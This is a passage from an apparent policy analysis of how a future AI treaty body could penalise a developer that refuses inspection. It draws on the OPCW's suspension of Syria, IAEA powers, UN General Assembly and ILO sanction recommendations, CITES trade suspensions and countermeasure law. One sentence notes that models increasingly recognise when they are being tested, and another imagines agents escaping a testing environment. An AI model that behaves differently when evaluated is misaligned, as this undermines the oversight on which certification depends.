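Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Executive Council, and to hold office in the organisation. The OPCW cannot expel a member, and Syria kept nearly all its other rights. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, notes that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. It also still had to declare and destroy its weapons and admit inspectors. An AI treaty should likewise keep D's duties in force during a suspension, because releasing D from the rules would benefit it.

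To regain its rights, Syria had to complete the three tasks that the Executive Council had set in July 2020: declare the sites behind the attacks of March 2017, declare its remaining chemical weapons, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. The Director-General then had to report that Syria had done so.

Assad's government completed none of these tasks. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats* records that Syria had some contact with the OPCW in 2023 and provided some additional information, but concerns about hidden weapons remained. That November the Conference moved to the last two steps of Article XII. It recommended that members keep certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria, the first such recommendation in the treaty's history (OPCW, 2023).

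Every chemical attack that the OPCW's investigators have attributed to Syrian forces took place before 2021, so the suspension cannot explain why no later attacks have been attributed to them. It probably had little effect on Assad, because his government kept losing votes anyway and Russia could still speak for Syria in the Executive Council.

Syria's conduct changed after Assad lost power. From March 2025 the new authorities let OPCW teams visit sites and interview former weapons experts. The OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the weapons programme, besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area.

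The new government was cooperating, but it was far from meeting the condition for regaining its rights. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed any of the three tasks and that 19 of 26 questions remained open. The new officials could not declare weapons they didn't know about, and the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) mentions missing documents, lost expertise and damage from air strikes among their difficulties.

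In October 2025, the Executive Council adopted a decision encouraging the Conference to reconsider Syria's suspension. The Conference changed the rule in November with the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". Syria added previously hidden facilities and weapons to its declaration in June 2026. On 9 July, exactly six years after setting the three tasks, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that 67 states sponsored the decision.

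Restoring the rights was sensible, since keeping them suspended would have punished the new government for what its predecessor had hidden, but it is weak evidence that suspension works as leverage. AP (2026) describes the decision as a reward for cooperation, but also reports that the United States had announced a day earlier that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That was presumably worth far more than a vote in The Hague to a poor country that wants foreign trade and investment. Both 2025 decisions state that they create no precedent, but the next suspended government will surely cite them.

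### What the nuclear agency can take back

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its members more tangible benefits, including materials, equipment and technical help, so it has more to withdraw. If a state breaks its commitments, Article XII of the IAEA's Statute requires the board to first call on the state to fix the breach, and to report the case to all members and to the UN. If the state does not fully correct the breach within a reasonable time, the board can reduce or stop assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

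Wasil and colleagues overlook these powers, though they are right that the agency cannot ban trade or freeze assets. The board can direct a cut in assistance from another member, not just in the agency's own services.

Article XIX allows the agency to suspend the rights of a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it, if the board recommends suspension and two-thirds of the members present and voting in the General Conference agree. Members can lose their vote more easily for not paying their contributions. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote automatically, unless the General Conference accepts that the member could not avoid falling behind.

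The agency has seldom used these penalties. In June 1994 its board stopped all assistance to North Korea except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007 the board cut back projects in Iran, but it was carrying out sanctions that the Security Council had already ordered. The agency appears never to have suspended a member's rights for persistent violations.

One reason is probably that the penalty is small compared with what a government expects to gain from a nuclear weapon. Another is that the agency wants to keep its inspectors in the country, and a government that loses the agency's assistance has less reason to tolerate them. An AI body would face the same difficulty with a developer that needs nothing from it.

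### What an AI body could withdraw

No AI body today grants any rights worth suspending, so this penalty depends on what a future body offers. To change D's mind through money alone, that body would have to withdraw benefits worth more than $1 billion a month to D.

#### Votes

D has no vote in the council, but P does if it has joined. The body could suspend P's vote, as the OPCW suspended Syria's, if P fails to make D obey. Under the two-tier decision, however, P has a veto over binding orders. If two-thirds of the council could suspend P's vote, they could remove that veto and then pass a binding order. P would foresee this when deciding whether to join. The treaty should therefore protect votes on binding orders and let the council suspend only P's other votes, such as those on budgets and appointments.

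#### Shared research and computing

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for a joint international laboratory and for sharing the benefits of AI with countries that do not lead in it. A small developer might depend on a shared computing centre, but D has its own, so losing access to a shared one would do it little harm.

The body could become a more valuable customer to D. One argument in the review is that leading states might share their technology to win more of the world market. If the body bought access to AI models for poorer countries, D might earn $2 billion a year from the contract. Losing the contract would hurt D, but it would offset only a sixth of what D gains from its breach.

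#### Incident alerts

Developers could report accidents and attacks to the body, which would warn the others. The body should keep sending D urgent warnings, even though it could easily cut D off. If a developer elsewhere discovered that its agents could escape from a common testing environment, D's oversized model would be the one people least wanted to leave unprotected. The body should suspend only the extras, such as detailed case files and the tools that other developers have built in response.

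#### Safety certificates

A certificate can be worth far more to a developer than anything the body funds itself, because others attach consequences to it. If the willing states allow only certified models on their markets, suspending D's certificate puts its $16 billion there at risk without any new decision by those governments. States "elsewhere" might rely on the same certificate because they cannot test models themselves. Then $22 billion would be at risk, and the breach would no longer be profitable once D lost about 55% of that amount.

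The body would have to be careful about certifying that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its tests could not show that a model was "safe", as Scholefield and colleagues note. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so showing this is no easier now. A certificate could instead confirm that D admits inspectors, keeps within the training limit and protects its models from theft. The body could then suspend the certificate as soon as D refused an inspection, without proving that any model was dangerous.

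The body could start with the certificates of D's new models, since hospitals and banks would need time to replace the older ones.

#### Permission to train

The body could also require a licence for every large training run and withdraw D's. In principle this is the most powerful measure, because it concerns the dangerous activity itself, but it also depends most on P.

### A pause order that the home state ignores

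Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty built around a power to suspend development. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold for computing power. Developers above it would have to let government testers examine the inside of their models during training and submit to audits of their security and management. They could continue development only while the institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable.

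The paper's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its recommendations give the institutes less power. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty should ensure that development stops, and those states have "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing this. In practice, the institutes would therefore tell P to stop D, and P would decide whether to do so.

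P could often prevent the order. Some tests require access to secret parts of a model and testers with security clearance, and according to the review, institutes may be able to run these only on models from their own country. Other institutes would have to accept the results. P's institute would therefore examine D, and P could protect D with a favourable report. The proposal has no voting rule for when the institutes of other countries disagree.

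It also leaves unclear how to treat D's refusal. Developers have to convince the institutes that a model is acceptable, which D has not done. But the duty to stop a run begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, and they know very little about a model they haven't been allowed to test. Adding a sentence that treats a refused test as a failed one could solve this.

If the institutes order a pause and P ignores it, the order can still have some effect outside P. Under a plan by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, computing providers would refuse service to developers without a licence. If D were using 100,000 chips for its run and renting a fifth of them in the willing states, the providers there would have to switch those chips off. A run that should have taken 150 days would then take about 188, assuming the work divides perfectly.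 D would lose about five weeks and some money, and would probably rent all its chips at home next time.

The order would also change P's legal position. Until then, P could say it was looking into the matter. If P has joined the treaty, each day of non-compliance after the order would be a datable breach by P itself.

The most useful effect may be on the finished model. The body could refuse to certify any model that D trained in defiance of the order, and any later model that D built from it. D could finish the run but would have trouble selling the model in the willing states. D might try to hide where a new model came from, so the body should ask it to prove the origin with training records. Refusing certificates would not affect a model that D or P wanted only for its own use.

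These effects would stop the computers in P only if the chips needed regular permission to run, as Aarne and Petrie propose. If a run looks immediately dangerous and P ignores an order to pause it, the order gives the other states a clear legal record but does very little to make them safer.

### When to lift the suspension of D

The OPCW tried two kinds of condition for restoring Syria's rights, and neither suits D well. The first was clear but all-or-nothing, so it gave a cooperative government no credit until the last question was settled. The second, "any progress made", could justify almost any decision. D should be able to earn its rights back in stages known in advance.

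The council suspended D for refusing an inspection, so most of the suspension should end when the refusal does. The body has to define what counts as ending the refusal, or D could allow a token visit and claim to have complied. Inspectors should be able to enter the data centre, examine the chips and the records of what they computed, and question the people who ran the training. If D has deleted the records, it should still count as refusing. This rule would have been unfair to Syria's new government, which inherited gaps in its files, but D would have known from the start that it had to keep its records.

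The body should withhold the certificate for the model D is training until the inspectors have established how large the run was, even if it restores D's other rights sooner. Otherwise, if the run began on 1 March 2027 and takes 150 days, D could keep the inspectors out until it ends on 29 July, admit them the next day and have a finished model to sell. The inspectors should have to report within thirty days of entering, with one extension, so that they cannot prolong the suspension indefinitely.

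| What the inspectors confirm | What D gets back |
|---|---|
| D has given them the access they asked for | Shared research and computing, supply contracts, and certificates for its other models |
| The run stayed within the limit | Everything else, at once |
| The run broke the limit, but D has stopped it and locked the model away under seal | The right to apply for certificates for unrelated new models |
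| D has kept to the rules for six months under regular inspection | Permission for large training runs |

The last two rows apply only if the inspectors find that the run was too large. That would be a new case with its own finding, hearing and vote, and the council would also have to decide what happens to the sealed model. Letting D release it after a short penalty would make breaking the limit worthwhile. Requiring D to delete it would be harsh if tests showed that it was harmless, and the prospect of deletion would make D less willing to admit inspectors. A fair compromise might be to keep the model sealed until the limit rises enough to allow a run of that size.

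Each right should return without a vote once the inspectors report that D has complied. Otherwise P's rivals could keep D suspended even after it complied, which would give D little reason to do so. The council would still need its power to lift measures early, since drafters cannot foresee every change as large as the fall of Assad. A new chief executive at D would not be enough to justify lifting them early. The Syrian state kept all its duties when its government fell, and D's duties should likewise pass to new managers and to any company that buys the model.

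## Recommending sanctions to other states

Suspending D's rights deprives D only of what the body itself provides. The $16 billion a year that D earns in the willing states depends on their governments, and after P's veto the body can only ask those governments to act. Dozens of governments have acted on some requests of this kind, but other requests have had almost no effect.

### What a recommendation does in law

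A recommendation does not oblige states to act, but an organisation can use one to instruct its own staff. If the AI council asks governments to report by a certain date, its secretariat has to collect the reports and may spend money doing so. The UN General Assembly has used its power under Article 22 of the Charter to set up committees for this purpose, as the United Nations University's *Sanctions and Sanctioning Measures* (2024) describes.

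Some national laws also refer to decisions by international bodies. When the US Congress banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, it cited a 2000 recommendation on forced labour by the International Labour Organization. It also required the Secretary of State to consult the organisation before reporting that workers' rights had improved enough to lift the ban.

The political effect is probably larger. A minister who shuts D out alone can be accused of opposing P or of favouring D's local competitors. If two-thirds of an international council has requested the exclusion, the minister can answer both accusations better by pointing to the request, and can also cite it in court if D sues.

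### The General Assembly

The AI council can address its members, but some of the states "elsewhere", where D earns another $6 billion, may not have joined. They do belong to the General Assembly, where P has one vote out of 193 and no veto. Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on anything the Charter covers, Article 11 specifically includes peace and security, and Article 14 lets it recommend measures for the "peaceful adjustment of any situation". Under Article 12, the Assembly must not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, but Ramsden (2021), in *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability*, explains that in practice the two bodies now work in parallel.

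Under Article 18, recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count, as at the OPCW.

The best-known procedure for getting around a veto dates from the Korean War. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), sponsored by the United States and passed by 52 votes to 5, commits the Assembly to step in whenever disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from doing its job. The Assembly may then recommend "collective measures", including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so P could not veto it.

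Larry Johnson argued in *Uniting for Peace* (2014) that the Assembly mostly no longer needs this resolution to recommend measures after a veto. Stefan Talmon agreed in *The Legalizing and Legitimizing Function of UN General Assembly Resolutions* (2014), noting that the Assembly didn't mention Uniting for Peace in 1965 when it urged states to boycott all trade with Portugal over its colonies. But the procedure does make a case harder to ignore. According to the United Nations University's *The World Needs an Assembly, Not a Board, of Peace*, the Assembly has recently responded to vetoes in less than a month. Since 2022 it has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, so a veto by P would put D on its agenda.

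The International Court of Justice considered the limits of the General Assembly's powers in its *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962. Several states, including the Soviet Union and France, had refused to pay for peacekeeping in Egypt or the Congo, partly because they thought the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The judges advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were proper UN expenses. They held that the Charter gives the Security Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace, though only the Council can order enforcement. They did not have to decide whether the Assembly may recommend sanctions. The opinion seems to leave room for it, since states may refuse a recommendation, and the Assembly has continued to make such recommendations.

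#### China and North Korea, 1951

When the Assembly first recommended sanctions, a permanent member was protecting the target. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War on North Korea's side, and the Soviet Union had vetoed a Council resolution calling on them to leave. On 1 February 1951 the Assembly declared China an aggressor by 44 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions, according to United Nations records.

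On 18 May it recommended that every state stop shipping arms, petroleum, atomic materials and other strategic goods to areas under Chinese communist or North Korean control. The vote was 47 to 0, with 8 abstentions. Dawn reported at the time that the abstainers were Sweden and seven Asian and Arab countries, including India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union and four allies refused to vote, arguing that only the Security Council could order an embargo. The United Nations University's *Korea (1951)* (2024) adds that states were to report their actions to an Additional Measures Committee, which would advise on whether to extend or relax the embargo.

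About 45 countries complied with the embargo, according to a 1954 estimate that Ramsden cites. The UN had only sixty members at the time. But conditions were unusually favourable to compliance, because sixteen members had troops in Korea and the United States had already banned its own trade with China. The Soviet Union kept supplying its allies, and the war lasted another two years. The embargo is good evidence that governments will follow a recommendation they already agree with, but weak evidence that their compliance changes the target's behaviour.

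#### South Africa from 1962

Support for sanctions against South Africa was also wide, but some of the country's main trading partners opposed them. On 6 November 1962 the Assembly asked states to break off diplomatic relations, close their ports to South African ships, boycott South African goods and stop all exports to the country, including arms. The resolution passed by 67 votes to 16, with 23 abstentions, so 81% of the states that voted for or against it were in favour. The United States, Britain, France and Japan voted against it and went on trading with South Africa.

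The recommendation had some effect through the Security Council. When the Council adopted its voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963, it cited the Assembly's resolution as evidence of world opinion. It later made that embargo compulsory but never ordered a general trade ban. In April 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed four resolutions for wider sanctions over South Africa's rule in Namibia. An emergency session of the Assembly then asked states to end all dealings with South Africa.

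The United Nations University credits the Assembly's repeated calls with helping to mobilise governments and societies against apartheid. That seems fair, but resistance inside South Africa, the withdrawal of foreign banks and the end of the Cold War also mattered. The United States adopted broad sanctions only in 1986, 24 years after the Assembly's first request, whereas D needs about 150 days for its training run.

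The harm sanctions do to D depends less on how many governments vote for them than on *uptake*, the share of the relevant market in countries that apply them. Sanctions by sixty-seven countries that buy almost nothing from D would harm it less than sanctions by the five or six where it has most of its foreign customers.

#### The Assembly's more recent practice

Since about 1980 the Assembly has become much more sceptical of sanctions. Many of its members have been targets, and it regularly passes resolutions condemning "unilateral coercive measures", which usually means any sanctions the Security Council has not approved. It still sometimes recommends sanctions, however. In June 2021, after the military coup in Myanmar, it voted 119 to 1 to call on states to prevent arms from reaching the country.

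World Politics Review judged that this call had little impact. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, counted at least $1 billion of arms and related imports in the two years after the coup. He named Russian and Chinese suppliers, but also companies in Singapore, whose government had voted for the resolution. His public reporting embarrassed Singapore's government into investigating, and shipments from the country's companies fell from almost $120 million to about $10 million in a year. But the buyers moved to Thailand, where purchases through local companies doubled to nearly $130 million over the same period.

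The vote most relevant to D took place in September 2024. The Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to call for sanctions on people and companies that help to maintain Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. The International Court of Justice had found that presence unlawful two months earlier. The United States, which has often used its Security Council veto to protect Israel, voted against the resolution but could not block it. The Assembly can therefore recommend measures against companies even when a permanent member objects. But the resolution left each government to decide which companies it covered, so a government could easily choose to do nothing.

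### Article 33 of the labour organisation

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sends its recommendations to companies and trade unions as well as governments, because all three vote in its annual Conference. If a state ignores the findings of an ILO commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets its Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient". The original constitution of 1919 explicitly mentioned economic measures. States removed those words in 1946 but kept the article broad enough to allow such measures.

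The Conference has used Article 33 only three times.

#### Myanmar, 2000

In 1998 a commission of inquiry found that Myanmar's military government was using forced labour on a large scale. In June 2000 the Conference voted by 257 to 41, with 31 abstentions, to ask governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure those relations did not help the forced labour continue. It delayed the measures until 30 November to give the government time to comply. The Conference did not specify any sanctions, so an employer could conclude that its relations needed no change.

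Myanmar issued an order against forced labour in October, a month before the deadline. It accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints procedure in 2007, and the ILO lifted most of its restrictions in 2012. The union federation BWI (2025) argues that Article 33 compelled these steps. The timing of the October order supports this, but forced labour continued for years afterwards. The later progress also followed heavy American and European sanctions and the start of political reform, so the ILO's contribution is hard to judge.

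#### Belarus, 2023

An ILO commission found serious violations of trade union rights in Belarus in 2004. The Conference did not invoke Article 33 until June 2023, after the government had dissolved the independent unions and imprisoned their leaders. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the authorities, and limited the ILO's own technical help to carrying out the commission's recommendations.

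Belarus did not restore the unions. Their best-known leader, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, left prison in September 2025 under a deal in which the United States eased sanctions on the national airline. The European Union had withdrawn trade preferences over the same violations in 2007, sixteen years before the resolution, so Article 33 added little economic pressure.

#### Myanmar again, 2025

The ILO moved faster after Myanmar's 2021 coup, though still slowly. Myanmar Labour News' *Statement welcoming the decision of the 353rd session of the Governing Body* lists the steps: a commission of inquiry in 2022, its report in 2023, a decision to use Article 33 in November 2024 and a list of proposed measures in March 2025. The Conference adopted the resolution on 5 June 2025. Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025) reports that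 it did so by consensus.

The Conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the military authorities and suspend any that supported the abuses. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in Southeast Asia, gives technical cooperation, investment and trade as examples, and stresses that the ILO cannot force anyone to act. Myanmar's labour ministry called the resolution politically motivated and said it would not affect any business, as Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reported the next day.

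The European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) describes some of the results after ten months. Myanmar had released three prominent trade unionists in October 2025 and nine other labour activists in February 2026. The EU still described the authorities' non-compliance as deliberate and reported that forced labour continued, including through conscription. The ILO was working on a system for documenting violations confidentially. The EU promised to keep working with the ILO but announced no new trade measure.

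Threatening to use Article 33 may work better than using it. Bangladesh faces a complaint about labour inspection and union rights, and has been reporting to the Governing Body on a road map of reforms (ILO, 2026). Its large clothing industry depends on foreign buyers. D would worry for the same reason, but only if its customers expected their governments to take a recommendation seriously.

### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

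The most practical model is CITES, the convention that regulates international trade in endangered species. When a country repeatedly breaks the rules, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that all members suspend trade with it in some or all of the protected species. Customs officers already check permits for this trade at the border, so a government only has to tell them to stop accepting permits from that country. The convention expressly allows members to be stricter than its rules require.

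On 27 March 2023 CITES recommended that its members stop all commercial trade with Mexico in protected species. Mexico had failed to produce an adequate plan against illegal fishing in the Gulf of California, where nets had nearly wiped out the vaquita, a small porpoise. The suspension covered crocodile leather and other products that Mexico exports under CITES permits. CITES lifted it on 13 April, after 17 days, because Mexico had delivered an acceptable plan. However, Mexico only had to submit a better plan to get its trade back, and the vaquita is still close to extinction.

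Other suspensions stay in force for years. UNEP-WCMC's *Report on Standing Committee recommendations to suspend trade* (2018) covers only recommendations that were more than two years old. *Holding governments accountable for their commitments* examined three rounds of CITES reviews of the seahorse trade, covering 78 countries. Many countries did not respond or sent very little information. CITES made recommendations to only four, and some large exporters escaped further review by announcing export bans that proved unreliable.

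These figures describe the countries under review. It is harder to find out how many importing countries apply a suspension, because smuggled goods do not appear in permit records. An AI body would have a similar problem if D's customers reached its models through an intermediary.

CITES has also applied its suspensions mostly to weaker states. Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 in force at one point, all against developing countries. The Standing Committee did recommend one against Italy in 1992, so a rich country can be a target. But an AI body that first sought sanctions against a small developer in a poor country would probably lose many of the votes it would later need against D.

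The Standing Committee has sometimes recommended suspensions under later resolutions rather than the convention itself. Scanlon describes how several members objected when it did this over plans to stop ivory smuggling. An AI treaty should therefore list the measures that the council may recommend. TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance* notes that CITES can put a suspension on hold while a country makes progress. A pause would work less well against D, which could use the extra months to finish its run.

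### Whether governments may lawfully act on a recommendation

A government can take many measures against D without anyone's permission. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another legal duty requires it. A state can therefore usually stop buying D's models for its own ministries, end research grants or refuse visas to D's executives. Such acts are unfriendly but lawful. *Countermeasures of Others*, an article on how states can cooperate against lawbreakers, points out that at least some sanctions do not violate any right of the target state.

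P might argue that the willing states were interfering in its internal affairs. *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions* (Barber, 2021) reads the 1986 Nicaragua judgment as making interference unlawful only if it is coercive and concerns a matter that the state is free to decide for itself. If P has joined the AI agreement, it is no longer free to decide for itself how large training runs may be. If P stayed outside, its argument is stronger, but the judges did not consider even a complete American trade embargo on Nicaragua to be unlawful interference.

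Sanctions become difficult when a willing state would have to break a promise to P. A trade agreement may forbid a ban on one country's company, although many have exceptions for national security. An investment treaty may protect D's offices and data centres. To break such a promise lawfully, the state's sanction must qualify as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted in response to another state's breach.

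#### The conditions for a countermeasure

The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The target state must have broken international law. The responding state must first ask it to comply and offer to negotiate, except when taking urgent steps to protect its own rights. The response must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must not involve force or violate basic human rights.

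All of these rules concern states, not developers such as D. P breaks the law only if it has joined the agreement and fails to make D obey. If P never joined, other states cannot use countermeasures against it and can use only measures that are lawful anyway.

D may also have rights of its own. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, which hurt American-owned producers. Mexico later defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States in a dispute over sugar, but three arbitration tribunals rejected this defence. Two held that a countermeasure against a state cannot cancel rights that belong to that state's investors. The third disagreed but found that Mexico had not met the conditions for a countermeasure. One producer, Cargill, won about $77 million. A willing state that seized D's data centre could face a similar claim even if P was clearly in the wrong.

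#### States that the breach does not directly injure

Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) explains that a state counts as injured if the target owed the duty to it individually, or if the breach affects it specially or radically changes the position of every state in the agreement. The Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example where a breach changes every state's position, because each member disarms only on condition that the others do too. A limit on training runs works in much the same way, so there is a good argument that P's breach injures every member of the AI agreement. The drafters could settle the matter by saying so in the text.

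Without such a clause, P would probably reply that one oversized run does not radically change anyone's position. The willing states would then have to claim a right to act on behalf of the community of states, and lawyers have argued about that right for decades. The Commission provisionally accepted it in 2000 but backed away a year later after several influential governments objected. Article 54 of the final text leaves the question open by providing only that the rules do not prejudice any "lawful measures" such states may take.

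Supporters of this right point to what states do. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, finds that there were already far more examples of such countermeasures in 2001 than the Commission had noticed, and that the number has grown since. Barber notes that several scholars also find the Commission's narrow rule hard to reconcile with the idea that every state has a legal interest in protecting human rights.

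Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, is not persuaded that states have this right under customary law. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law allows or requires it, and governments that impose sanctions seldom say that they are breaking a rule but are entitled to. She thinks the Commission was right to leave the question out. Governments also disagree. In 2019 Estonia supported such countermeasures in response to cyberattacks, and France rejected them a few months later. Chatham House concludes that there is not yet enough evidence for the right, though support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

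Hofer's objection seems stronger for now, because much of the practice consists of measures that may have been lawful anyway. Most of the examples also concern wars and atrocities. A government that relied on them to justify punishing a refused inspection would take a considerable legal risk.

#### What the recommendation adds

A binding order from the Security Council would protect states whose sanctions break a trade agreement, since under Article 103 of the Charter it takes priority over other treaties. Ramsden describes two views of what an Assembly recommendation can do. On the narrow view, it changes nothing, and a state that breaks a trade agreement still needs its own legal defence. On the broad view, the Assembly takes over some of the Council's authority when a veto blocks it, so states that follow the Assembly's recommendation are protected. A UN committee supported the broad view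 in 1951, when it wrote that states should not be legally liable for carrying out the UN's collective measures.

Ramsden admits that the only real precedent for the broad view is the Korean embargo. He and Barber both expect a more modest benefit, which is that a court will tend to presume the sanctions are lawful if a large majority finds that P has broken the law and that the response is proportionate. A finding by an AI council would presumably carry less weight than one by the whole Assembly, unless P had agreed in the treaty to accept the council's findings.

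For D, the position looks roughly like this:

| Measure by a willing state | Lawful without a countermeasure? |
|---|---|
| End government purchases and research grants | Usually, unless an agreement on public contracts protects D |
| Refuse any new model without a safety certificate, whoever made it | Usually, if the rule is the same for every developer |
| Ban D's models but not similar ones from other companies | Depends on the trade agreement with P and its security exception |
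| Freeze D's local property | Often not, and D may have its own claim for compensation |

The willing states should start with the first two measures. Neither depends on a theory about countermeasures, and together they could cost D much of its business.

### A recommendation against D

In the hypothetical timetable, the panel published its finding against D on 5 April 2027 and the council's second vote took place on 14 April. The text that the council adopts that day, assuming P has joined the agreement, might contain these points:

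1. **Finding.** D refused an inspection on 1 March 2027 and broke the agreement. P has not made D comply, and the council calls on it to do so by 30 April.
2. **Target.** The measures apply to D, to every company that controls D or that D controls, and to D's models when a reseller offers them under another name. They do not apply to P's other companies.
3. **Immediate measures.** From 15 April, governments should sign no new contracts with D, allow no new D model on their markets and stop local providers from renting D computing power for training.
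4. **Closing the market.** From 15 May, governments should end sales of D's existing models. Hospitals, banks and other essential services have until 15 October to switch.
5. **Safeguards.** D may challenge each government's measures in that government's courts. Urgent security warnings and repairs continue. No government should penalise companies in other countries for dealing with D.
6. **Reports.** Each government reports by 15 June what it has done, or why it has done nothing. On 30 June the secretariat publishes the answers and the names of governments that did not reply, and it updates the list every three months.
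7. **End.** The measures end when inspectors confirm that D has given them the access they asked for, except that the model from the disputed run stays off the market until they know how large the run was. Otherwise everything in this recommendation expires on 14 April 2028 unless two-thirds of those voting renew it.

The list of measures is much more specific than anything the ILO has adopted under Article 33. A government can still refuse, but it cannot claim to have complied by reviewing its relations with D and finding nothing wrong. The published list would do for D's customers what Andrews's reports did in Singapore, and should quickly show whether sales are moving through a neighbouring country.

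The deadline for P comes two weeks before governments close their markets, so those that may need to rely on countermeasures can show that P had a chance to comply. They should also offer to negotiate with P during that time. If P had never joined, the council would have to leave out its complaint about P, and governments could close their markets only as far as their trade agreements allowed.

The safeguards are partly meant to win votes. Barber argues that the Assembly's resolutions against unilateral sanctions are best understood as objecting to particular abuses, such as harm to ordinary people, a lack of fair procedure and penalties on companies in other countries. She therefore suggests that a recommendation should include protections against these abuses. Governments that normally oppose sanctions could then support the recommendation without contradicting themselves. However, protecting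 companies in other countries leaves resellers outside the willing states free to keep dealing with D.

The end date should make it easier for hesitant governments to agree, but D might wait for the measures to expire. Suppose essential services bring in a quarter of the $16 billion that D earns in the willing states. If all those governments followed the timetable, D would lose about $13 billion in revenue by 14 April 2028. Its breach would have earned it about $13.5 billion by then, so the breach would still be profitable after the first year. From October onwards, though, D would be losing over $1.3 billion a month while gaining $1 billion from the breach. It would have good reason to give in if it expected the council to renew the measures, but to hold out if it thought P could persuade a few members to change their votes.

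## Making governments apply a recommendation

The recommendation of 14 April is for governments to close their markets to D, but each of them has a reason to leave this to the others. If D gives in, every country benefits from a training limit that developers respect, but only the countries that shut D out bear the resulting losses.

Suppose that in the invented case the willing states' $16 billion market is divided among ten governments. D earns $7 billion in one large bloc, $2 billion in each of three mid-sized countries and $500 million in each of six small ones. In one of the mid-sized countries, losing D's models would cost customers $200 million a year, while D's compliance would be worth $500 million.

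If the other nine governments act, D loses $14 billion, more than the $12 billion its breach is worth, and gives in without this country's help. If the others cost D only $6 billion, D holds out whatever this country does. The country's decision matters only when the others cost D between $10 billion and $12 billion, and no minister can know in advance whether they will. In every other case, the country saves $200 million by staying open to D. It may also attract some of D's resellers, as Thailand attracted Myanmar's arms buyers when they left Singapore.

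A treaty can oblige its members to act, as the Chicago Convention does for airlines. But a government that breaks that obligation risks little more than its vote in the organisation, so the temptation to break it remains.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes penalising governments that fail to enforce minimum standards for AI. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree the standards and check whether each government enforces them. The organisation would certify countries, not developers, so the paper calls the approach *jurisdictional certification*.

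The idea comes partly from aviation. ICAO, the international aviation body, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States without examining each airline. Similarly, ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that fails the international shipping standards, and they may delay other ships that have called at that country's harbours.

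To earn a certificate, a country would need to license the training of models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to account for the chips they buy. The organisation would judge whether the national regulator enforces these rules in practice. Countries without the staff for this could ask the organisation to inspect their companies. The leading AI states would inspect their own, so that foreigners do not learn trade secrets. P's regulator would therefore inspect D, and the organisation would assess that regulator. P would fail the assessment if it let D turn all inspectors away.

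Two trade bans would make the certificate valuable. Certified states would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain also had a certificate. This would cover D's models and products that contain them, such as a car made in a third country. Certified states would also refuse to sell chips, other inputs and advanced models to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the groups of states that control exports of weapons technology, whose members agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. P could not then turn to a more willing exporter.

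#### How the incentive changes

The most important part of the proposal is an optional rule that would require each state, after some lead time, to write both bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Offenders would then be punished by default unless governments organised to prevent it, whereas punishment usually depends on a few governments finding the political will to act.

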